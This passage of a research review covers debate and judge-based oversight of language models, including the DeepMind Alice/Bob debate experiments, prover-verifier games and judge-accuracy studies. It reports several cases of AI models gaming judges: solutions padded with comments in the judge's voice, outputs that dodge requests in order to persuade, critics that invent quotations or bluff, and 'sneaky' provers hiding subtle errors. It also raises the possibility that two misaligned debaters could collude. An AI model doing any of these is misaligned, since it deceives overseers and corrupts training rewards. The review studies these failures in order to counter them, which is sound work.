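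Making the judge answer first did help. The 4B judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own, yet when Zhou told it to recompute the answer it was checking, it still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%. The judge had the necessary ability but didn't use it while it had a plausible answer to check. Measuring the capability gap by how well each party solves the problems would not have revealed this.

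A judge that first solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. This limit helps little if the judge usually gets the problem wrong. On programming problems, answering first helped judges with 8 billion parameters or more but made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly easier to fool. The remedy therefore works least well for weak judges, which need it most.

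### Judges that reason before they score

Wang's judges replied with a single word. Letting a judge reason first is an obvious improvement, but it may only change what the model learns to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on requests with no single correct answer, such as writing tasks. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, trained other models against those judges, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

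Every model trained against a judge that didn't reason ended up hacking it. The judge's scores kept rising, while the scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and let the models reach a higher peak first, but even a 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall.

When the judges had also learned to imitate the larger model's reasoning, scores from gpt-oss-120b rose along with the judges' own. But the researchers found a problem when they read the outputs of the highest-scoring model, which had started as an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In more than 100 examples, it avoided the user's request and added text meant to persuade a judge that the response was good. This worked even when the judge's instructions warned about it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training and ranked the model above several much more capable ones for creative writing.

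The gap account does not easily explain this result, because a small model learned to fool far more capable judges. The result also complicates the judge account. On a fixed set of answers, the 14B judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more often than the 4B judge with reasoning did, yet training against them produced very different behaviour. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how it will treat the unusual answers a model finds during training.

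Such answers can also take a long time to appear. In training against the reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Wang's runs lasted at most 250 steps. The set-ups are too different to compare directly, but a judge that seems to work in a short run may still fail in a longer one.

### Whose mistakes the judge is reading

The false positive rate depends on which model made the mistakes as well as on the judge, though the judge account treats it as a property of the judge alone. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared how well models checked answers from weaker and stronger models, none of which had been trained against the checkers. Weak models often contradict themselves when they are wrong, which makes their answers easy to reject. Stronger models make fewer of these obvious errors, and checkers caught their wrong answers less often.

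Wang's figures from before training show the same pattern. All four judges accepted wrong answers from the larger model more often than from the smaller one. The rate was 55% against 45% for the 1.5B judge, and 22% against 16% for the 7B judge. Some of the difference may come from the problems, since those the larger model gets wrong are probably harder to judge. Still, a low initial false positive rate partly reflects the weakness of the model being judged, so using it to measure the judge's quality already includes some of the capability gap, and the two accounts partly overlap.

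*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer keeps using an old judge. The researchers trained judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models, then tested them on answers from stronger, newer ones. Each test showed the judge a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one whichever came first. On competition-level maths problems, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across all nine combinations of judge model and training method.

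These losses are small compared with the effects of training against a judge, and the strength of the answering models may not explain all of them. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers usually did somewhat worse on the weaker models' answers too, so unfamiliar answers seem harder to judge whether they come from stronger or weaker models. But the losses tended to be larger when the new answers came from stronger models.

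Retraining on the newer answers raised accuracy on them in every combination, by up to 7.6 points. Like retraining the judges in the image experiments, this required knowing which answers were correct.

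## Training a critic alongside the model

A developer can also protect a judge, without retraining it, by training a critic to argue against each answer before the judge votes. In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using much more capable models than Wang or Zhou had trained. The critic kept the judge reliable for longer, but only after the researchers stopped the critic from hacking the judge.

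### Alice answers, Bob objects, the judge votes

The game has two players, Alice and Bob, which are the same model with different instructions. Alice gets a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution. Bob reads the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short critique. The judge, a weaker model that is not trained, reads the problem, solution and critique, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in Alice's favor, and Bob's is the remaining share, so six votes out of eight give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

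Arnesen and colleagues also trained debaters, but assigned each one an answer to defend. Here Alice chooses the answer, so training can improve the answers as well as the arguments. Roughly half of each training batch trains the model as Alice and the rest trains it as Bob. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's solutions, according to a post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Bob is used only to make the rewards more accurate.

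Without an opponent, Alice benefits from every mistake the judge overlooks. Bob should reduce this benefit, because Bob is the same model as Alice and is rewarded when the judge notices the mistakes. The judge can concentrate on the step Bob disputes instead of searching the whole solution. A frozen judge doesn't improve during training, but Bob does, so the researchers hope the method will keep working as models become more capable.

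Bob also earns a reward when the judge rejects a correct answer. How harmful this is depends on TPR − FPR, which is how much more reward Alice can expect for a correct answer than for a wrong one. The figures below are invented.

| | No critic | Critic exposes real errors | Critic bluffs against every answer | Critic nearly always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 85% | 80% | 55% | 2% |
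| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| Alice's gain from being correct | 25 points | 50 points | 25 points | 1 point |

The bluffing critic makes the judge less accurate whenever most of Alice's answers are correct. But it lowers the reward for correct and wrong answers by the same amount, so Alice still gains as much from being correct. Training can therefore improve Alice's answers while the judge becomes less accurate. If the critic wins almost every time, Alice gets nearly the same reward for any answer and has little to learn from.

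### Competition problems and a weaker judge

The trained model was in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge.

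The researchers compared debate with a single-player version in which the judge saw only Alice's solution. In both, they used the reference answers only to measure the results. In a third version, they rewarded Alice for matching the reference answer, which gives an approximate upper limit on how well training on a judge's votes can work.

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FP be the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and let FN and TN be the numbers of correct and wrong answers that it rejects. Then

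MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of 0. Judges with the same accuracy can have different MCCs. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct. One judge accepts 72 of the correct answers and 18 of the 25 wrong ones. Another accepts 60 of the correct answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Both are right 79 times out of 100, but the first has an MCC of 0.35 and the second 0.51. The researchers used a falling MCC as their sign of reward hacking, whether the judge was accepting too many answers or rejecting too many.

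### Peak accuracy and lasting accuracy

When Alice trained alone, the rewards kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and Alice's accuracy peaked and then declined. With Bob in the game, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees Alice's solution only | 3 | 72.6% |
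| Judge also sees Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The share of the gap that debate recovered is its gain over the single player, divided by the gain from training on the reference answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

This percentage is less certain than the gain, because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of the researchers' interval, the same gain would be about two thirds of the gap. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they admit this is overconfident because they counted several answers to the same problem as independent.

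Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice. The researchers found each run's peak by comparing Alice's answers with the references. A developer who had such references could train on them directly and would not need a judge. Without them, the developer sees only the rewards, which keep rising while accuracy falls, and cannot tell when to stop training. The useful comparison is therefore between the models after long training, when debate's advantage is larger than two points because the single player's accuracy keeps falling.

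Debate also trains Alice more slowly. Only half of each batch goes to Alice's solutions, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable. This might explain some of the delay in hacking, though it doesn't readily explain the higher peak. When they matched players from neighbouring stages of training against each other, Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and Bob after about 25%.

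### What Alice learned without an opponent

When trained alone, Alice learned to add comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One problem concerns a secretary who receives nine letters during the day and always types the one on top of the pile. The solver has to count the possible typing orders after lunch, knowing only that the secretary has already typed letter 8. Alice answered 128 because she assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch. The secretary could also type it later in the afternoon or have typed it before lunch, so the correct answer is 704. The judge accepted Alice's solution, in which she added that Bob could find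 no flaws and that the judge would find the reasoning easy to follow.

Comments like these can accompany any answer, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some problems. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, Alice's skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They warn that even a few exploitable problems in the training set might strongly affect how the model behaves elsewhere.

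With Bob in the game, these comments did not appear in Alice's late solutions, although Alice still took shortcuts. In one, Alice minimised an expression by using the lowest value that a quantity seemed able to take. Bob replied, in fewer than 100 words, that the equation had only one real root at this value, while the problem needed three. The judge worked through the objection, agreed and rejected the answer.

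Two simpler remedies did worse than the single-player baseline. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Requiring Alice to write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### A weakened judge and players told to mislead

Alice, the trained model, scored 74.7%, not far above the judge's 67%. To widen the gap, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. They also added a version in which Alice could answer Bob's critique before the judge voted.

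Alice hacked the weakened judge faster than the normal one when playing alone. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and a critique followed by a rebuttal slowed it further. Accuracy was also highest with the rebuttal and lowest when Alice played alone. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge could train Alice to nearly the accuracy that the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference. The extra turn may have helped only the weakened judge because a judge that can't solve a problem has to rely more on what the players tell it.

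However, the rebuttals were not clearly argued. Alice answered in bold type and capital letters and accused Bob of misrepresenting the solution. Even so, the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics than it had without a rebuttal.

The team also tested starting training with instructions to mislead, telling Alice to hide a subtle mistake that led to a wrong final answer. At first Alice complied, sometimes so clumsily that the solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training, Alice learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and peak accuracy recovered to about its usual level. The recovery suggests that a correct solution was easier to defend to this judge than a disguised error. It happened with and without Bob, so it didn't depend on debate, but debate again kept the judge reliable for longer.

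With the weakened judge, the researchers also told Bob to argue for the wrong verdict. Bob invented errors throughout training and the judge kept believing them, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. This resembles the bluffing critic in the table above, which makes the judge's verdicts less accurate but still leaves Alice a reason to be correct.

Instructing a model to mislead is a mild test, because the reward directly opposes that instruction. A model that already had its own goal might be harder to correct. The team add in their post that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win. Two misaligned players could instead cooperate to fool the judge.

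### A critic that hacks the judge

In preliminary runs with no length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer. The judge favoured long texts, so Bob won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Bob has an advantage even without the judge's bias, because Alice has to write a solution that will withstand any objection, while Bob can read it before choosing his.

The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing any that ran over. Bob's private reasoning had no length limit. All three word limits gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words Bob became more aggressive, used bold type for emphasis and occasionally dominated the game.

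Telling Bob to be honest did not help. The usual instructions described Bob as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm a correct solution, and early in training Bob often did. But Bob earned nothing when all the votes went to Alice, and by late training Bob rarely conceded. Bob behaved the same way under instructions that asked for the strongest case against Alice. Some of Bob's critiques pointed to steps that Alice had skipped, and others quibbled over the wording of the problem. The normal judge usually rejected the quibbles.

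The weakened judge was much easier to fool. Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Khan and colleagues used a program to mark which quotations matched the story. A similar check would be easy here because a program can search Alice's short solution, but it would not catch false claims about the mathematics.

In their post, the team compare Bob to a defence lawyer who makes the best case regardless of guilt. On this view, Bob is allowed to lie because the developer keeps only Alice's solutions. The comparison holds only if correct answers keep a clear advantage over wrong ones despite his bluffs, and the team concede that they had hoped for better from Bob than demands in capital letters.

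*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* calls judge hacking the default outcome of debate training with current models and protocols, unless developers restrict the players. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* likewise describes preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge. Word limits have a drawback, because explaining a subtle error may take more than 150 words. They are also easier to set when the developer has the correct answers and can see accuracy collapse. Without those answers, a developer would still notice a critic that wins nearly every exchange, but might not be able to tell a critic that bluffs half the time from one that finds real errors.

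A further experiment suggests that part of Bob's difficulty is persuading the judge. The researchers kept Alice frozen and trained Bob with the reference answers. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions as correct or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear training signal, or too unlikely to change its verdict.

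### Rising accuracy under a failing judge

Another debate experiment from 2026 had a similar design but a different outcome. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They debated the harder questions in MATH, an older set of competition problems. In the shorter version of the debate, the critic spoke once. In the longer version, the proposer could reply to the critic, who then spoke last.

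The proposers became more accurate in both versions. They did better than a proposer without a critic and worse than one trained on the true answers. But in the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to criticize every solution harshly. In the longer version, it often first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

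This critic made reward hacking worse by the DeepMind team's definition, because the judge's verdicts no longer tracked whether solutions were correct. Yet the proposer kept improving, which is possible if harsh critiques reduce the rewards for correct and wrong solutions by similar amounts. A study that reports only judge accuracy or only the trained model's quality can therefore mislead readers about the other.

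*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points to differences in the models and the problems. Qwen3 could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most solutions to them correctly, so it had little left to learn about either task. The DeepMind team think this is why the experimenters limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made it weaker than it needed to be. The DeepMind team used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the models' parameters.

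These differences may explain why the Qwen3 critic had little to gain from learning to find real errors, but they don't explain why bluffing worked so well. The DeepMind critic also won by bluffing until the researchers imposed word limits, and the Qwen3 critic's 768 tokens allowed several hundred words. Speaking last probably helped too, at least in the longer version. The experimenters blamed that advantage and the critic's reward, which never favoured honesty. They suggested penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both players write their final statements at the same time.

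With Qwen3 itself as the judge, the same pattern developed more slowly. Its verdicts were almost perfect at the start, and proposers improved about equally with and without a critic. The published results come from a single run of each version, so small differences between them mean little.

### Whether the critic needs training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, used best-of-N sampling to study the critic separately from the proposer. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. After reading each exchange, a weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

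With all the scores available, the researchers could calculate how often a proposer of any strength would choose each solution. If *N* solutions stand in order of score and the best has rank *N*, the chance that best-of-*n* picks the solution with rank *k* is

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that none of the *n* samples ranks above *k*, and the second removes the cases where all of them rank below it. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The researchers used the same formula in reverse for the critic, favouring the critiques that lowered the judge's score most, so they could strengthen one player without changing the other.

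On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the judge more confident but the solutions less accurate. Adding an ordinary, randomly chosen critique removed this overfitting. A critique also counteracted judge hacking on formal proofs. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic.

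Selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing on average. Rebuttals raised accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where letting the proposer think for longer helped more. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also does not train its critics. It examines whether their critiques give a weaker judge better reward labels.

Although the averages don't show it, a stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually by finding an input on which the program failed. One wrong program used the formula *N* × *M* × (*N* × *M* + *N* − 1) to calculate the average length of a random walk. A weak critique tested *N* = 2 and *M* = 1 but mistakenly gave the true answer as 6, which matches the formula. The judge put the chance that the program was correct at 59%. A stronger critique tested the same case, correctly gave the answer as 4, and brought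 the judge's estimate down to zero.

The true answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first of two end points and an average of four more to reach the other. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails, but its own figure was also wrong. The judge evidently did not verify the number, so a false counterexample might just as easily have convinced it that a correct program was wrong.

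In a follow-up analysis beneath Arcadia Alignment's report, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy considerably, while picking the harshest critiques helped little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit of training a critic by showing the judge several critiques from a model without that training.

This conflicts with the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, in which a frozen critic worked no better than no critic. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference, because reinforcement learning can keep changing the solutions until they get past a critic that never changes. Best-of-N optimises less strongly and treats each question separately, so it would not reinforce a habit that works on all of them, such as writing comments in the judge's voice. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit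 and says stronger optimisation of the proposer might make a stronger critic more useful. The players also had to write without private reasoning, so critics often listed several false errors before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious.

### Training the checker as well

Earlier work had already trained a model against an adversary so that a weaker checker could follow its answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, checked them and was trained too. The prover had to convince the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role.

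In each round of training, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds. The prover then trained against this verifier. A convincing solution earned a positive reward if it was correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role, and a negative reward otherwise. Every solution that scored below average received −1, whatever the role. Both stages require knowing which solutions are correct, so unlike the DeepMind game, this method can't train on problems without known answers.

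Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover on correctness alone. It solved more problems, but its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than the original model's. When the prover was trained with a verifier instead, people became faster and more accurate at judging its helpful solutions over successive rounds. But this prover was less accurate than the one trained on correctness alone, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax.

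The sneaky solutions became harder for people to check, even though the same training made the other role's solutions easier to check. The sneaky solutions' errors became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The verifier also became more robust, as provers trained only to fool it needed more and more steps to succeed.

Narrowing the capability gap between the prover and the verifier did not always improve results. Training worked similarly with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust. The researchers suspect that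 a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings were the cause.

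## A judge who lacks the text and a judge who lacks the skill

When Khan and colleagues hid a story from their AI judges, debate raised the judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. In the Google DeepMind experiment of August 2026, the judge could read the whole maths problem and solution, and adding a critic raised the trained model's peak accuracy by only about two points. The two figures measure different things, but the first judges also lacked the text, while the second lacked skill. Debate may be better at supplying missing information than at making up for a lack of skill.

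Suppose the tenant from the beginning of the report has never seen her lease. One debater quotes a clause that lets the landlord keep the deposit if the flat needs repainting. The other quotes a later clause that exempts anyone who has lived there for two years. She understands the exemption as soon as she reads it, and a program can confirm that it is in the lease. Only the debater arguing against the landlord had a reason to mention it.

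Now suppose she has had the lease from the start but can't work out how the two clauses fit together. The debaters can only explain text she already has, and she has to assess their explanations with the same skill that wasn't enough for her to find the answer herself.

### What the quotations contributed

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by running debates and consultancies in which the models could present only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo argued, using best-of-16 sampling, and also judged. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was highest with quotations alone, so adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read.

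Kenton and colleagues conclude that checking quotations improved judges' accuracy more than argument did. They doubt that people overseeing superhuman systems would have such a tool. However, the arguments-only version removed the quotations along with the check, so the comparison doesn't show how much the check alone helped. Even with the check, AI judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

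Khan and colleagues expect any useful form of debate to rest on evidence that the judge can verify, but the kind of evidence would vary by field. Debaters might need a simulator for mathematics and experimental data for physics. They might also have to draw on a whole scientific literature instead of one story, and a model may know things from its training that it can't cite. Where a check is possible, a judge who lacks the skill to assess a claim may need only the result of the check. In Arcadia Alignment's programming debate, the judge accepted a counterexample with a wrong number. A simulation of the random walk would have exposed the error without requiring the judge to do the mathematics.

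### Two early studies in which arguments did not help

Two studies had found no benefit from debate on QuALITY before the hidden-story experiments. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 hired writers argued for correct and incorrect answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question and could use that time to search the whole story.

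The workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the extracts. Adding the arguments did not clearly help. Workers who said they had read the extracts did better than those who had not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither writer responded to the other. They therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. Judges could also abstain. With only a weak incentive to do so, they answered as follows:

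| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and extracts | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| With opposing arguments added | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Story and extracts, second judgment | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| With counter-arguments added | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The arguments seem to have done slight harm, but the differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers rewarded abstention more strongly, judges were wrong about equally often with and without arguments. Poor writing probably doesn't explain these results, because the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

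The early judges could look at the story, so they depended less on the writers. This probably explains these null results better than the short format does, since Khan and colleagues' judges did no better with more rounds either. The baseline was also much stronger, because judges who saw no arguments still saw the extracts that both writers had chosen, and those extracts are much of what a debate reveals to someone without the story. Parrish and colleagues were in effect comparing quotations alone with quotations plus arguments. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did worse when arguments were added to quotations, so the two groups' results are closer than they first appear.

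### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge has all the information. They used 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave every question two possible answers.

On three datasets, only the debaters could see the source text. These were QuALITY, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in which the debaters had an expert's explanation of the answer. Five datasets had no source text, so the judge saw everything the debaters saw:

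- the original GPQA
- MMLU, a broad collection of school and college exam questions
- GSM8K, with two Python programs as the possible solutions to each maths problem
- PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles
- TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tend to elicit popular falsehoods

The ninth dataset, MMMU, combined college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could process images, so the image questions had no weaker judge.

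Debate was better than assigned consultancy on all three types of task. For images, the main text of the study calls this difference significant, but an appendix does not. Comparing debate with direct answering gives a less favourable picture:

| Judge | Reading, text hidden | Maths, code, logic, science and facts, nothing hidden | Images, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse | Not tested |
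| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (*p* = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse | No significant difference (*p* = 0.11) |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped these two judges slightly or not at all when nothing was hidden from them. On the reading tasks, all four judges did better with the article than with a debate about it.

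### Room to improve and ability to use help

Some simple arithmetic helps to explain this pattern. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy without help, *f* the share of the judge's wrong verdicts that a debate corrects, and *s* the share of right verdicts that it spoils. Then

accuracy with debate = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

and debate helps only if (1 − *a*)*f* is larger than *as*.

If a debate corrected 40% of wrong verdicts and spoiled 10% of right ones (both figures are invented), a judge who was guessing would improve from 50% to 65%. A judge who was right 90% of the time would fall to 85%, because that judge starts with nine times as many right verdicts as wrong ones. This may be why debate made Gemini Pro 1.5 worse on questions where nothing was hidden. Those questions were probably also easier to answer without help, because their wrong options were random, while Khan and colleagues selected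 tempting ones.

Hiding the text from the judge lowers *a* but leaves the judge's ability to follow an argument intact, so *f* can stay high. Using a weaker model as the judge tends to lower both *a* and *f*. Gemma had plenty of room to improve on the reading tasks, but debate did not help it.

Kenton and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that models are less familiar with judging debates because developers mostly train and select them to answer questions directly. Some training in judging debates might improve the results. Telling the judges to reason before giving a verdict did not help and sometimes made them less accurate, perhaps because they relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

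The mistakes also differed. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges most often got a debate wrong because the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had chosen the wrong answer, and found that it had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't act on it. A stronger debater would choose better quotations, but it can't do much for a judge who doesn't understand a correct objection.

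Twelve debates on TruthfulQA failed for more varied reasons. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer found an interpretation that supported it. Only one failure came from a logical error by the judge. In another, the judge could not have determined the right answer without outside information, so a judge can lack necessary information even when the task hides nothing.

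### Stronger debaters when nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues varied debater strength by using Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5 and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 sampling. On reading tasks, the stronger models won more debates, and judges were more accurate with them. On tasks without a source text, win rates and judge accuracy both varied less from debater to debater. The researchers suggest that judges who can't see the text depend more on what the debaters tell them.

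Kenton and colleagues also compared the advantage of defending the correct answer across task types. The advantage was clearest on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, but there it did not clearly grow with the debater's rating. On reading tasks, it seemed to grow slightly. Each debater wrote only an opening statement in this test, so the researchers could not tell whether stronger models are better at refuting an opponent.

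A follow-up experiment repeated the test on 100 problems from GSM8K, each with a correct answer and a generated wrong one. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, debated each other, and four models judged. Debate was slightly better than consultancy but did not consistently improve on direct answering. Unlike in Khan and colleagues' study, more persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

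Persuasiveness in this tournament had little to do with general ability. GPT-4o was one of the most capable debaters, yet it came last with both Llama judges and no higher than fifth with the GPT judges, one of which was GPT-4o itself. Both GPT judges ranked the older GPT-3.5 Turbo first. The experimenters saw some evidence that judges favour debaters similar to themselves, and Kenton and colleagues suspected the same of their Gemini judges. The flat result therefore shows that persuading these judges was a poor sign of being right, but not what would happen if debaters became better at explaining mathematics.

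### When the model picks its own side

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy and introduced open debate, in which a second copy of the model has to defend the answer the first did not choose. They reused existing conversations for this, selecting those in which a model's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly.

They report that in open consultancy, the model convinced judges about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate was therefore close to zero, so training on these verdicts would reward correct choices little more than wrong ones. In open debate, judges were slightly less likely to accept a correct choice but much more likely to reject a wrong one.

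Overall accuracy partly hides this benefit. If the model chooses correctly in a share *c* of cases, a drop of one percentage point in judges' accuracy on those cases cancels out a gain of *c*/(1 − *c*) points on the cases where the model chooses wrongly.

| Task type | Model's own choice is correct | Points judges must gain on wrong choices to offset one point lost on correct ones |
|---|---|---|
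| Reading, text hidden | 88% | 7.3 |
| Maths, code, logic, science and facts | 84% | 5.3 |
| Images | 71% | 2.4 |

On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, while weaker judges did worse in open debate. A user who only wants the right answer may do better to defer to the model. A developer who trains on the verdicts also needs the judge to notice when the model is wrong, which judges did better in open debate.

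Judges caught fewer wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them than when the experimenter had assigned them. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. Assigned consultancy includes many wrong answers to easy questions, so it can overstate how well a judge would catch a model's real mistakes.

### Newer tests

More recent experiments still tend to use one kind of gap at a time. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) hides QuALITY stories from the judge, on the grounds that the judge must then decide solely on the quality of the arguments. Khan and colleagues' comparison of quotations and arguments casts doubt on that, since their judge did best with quotations alone.

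*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) tests a judge that is weaker at reasoning instead of one that lacks the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 argue about GSM8K problems, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini judges with or without a calculator. The benchmark compares the scores a model earns for arguing each side to measure whether the protocol rewards honesty, which judge accuracy alone can miss. These models are now old, and the paper calls for tests with reasoning models and more datasets. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also uses problems that the judge can see.

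The DeepMind experiment of August 2026 is the strongest evidence that debate can help across a reasoning gap. Its judge was fairly skilled and could check an objection once the critic had raised it, but still had room to improve. The critic also had to counter tricks that the other player had learned during training, whereas Kenton and colleagues' debaters were untrained and had no chance to develop such tricks.

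Researchers could isolate the effect of the kind of gap by comparing two judges with the same unaided accuracy on the same questions: a capable model without the source text and a weaker model with it. If the same debates helped the first judge more, the reason could not be that it had more room to improve. Kenton and colleagues came close to this test by using GPQA both with and without an expert explanation available to the debaters, but the explanation also made the debaters' task much easier.

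### Which gap resembles oversight of superhuman systems

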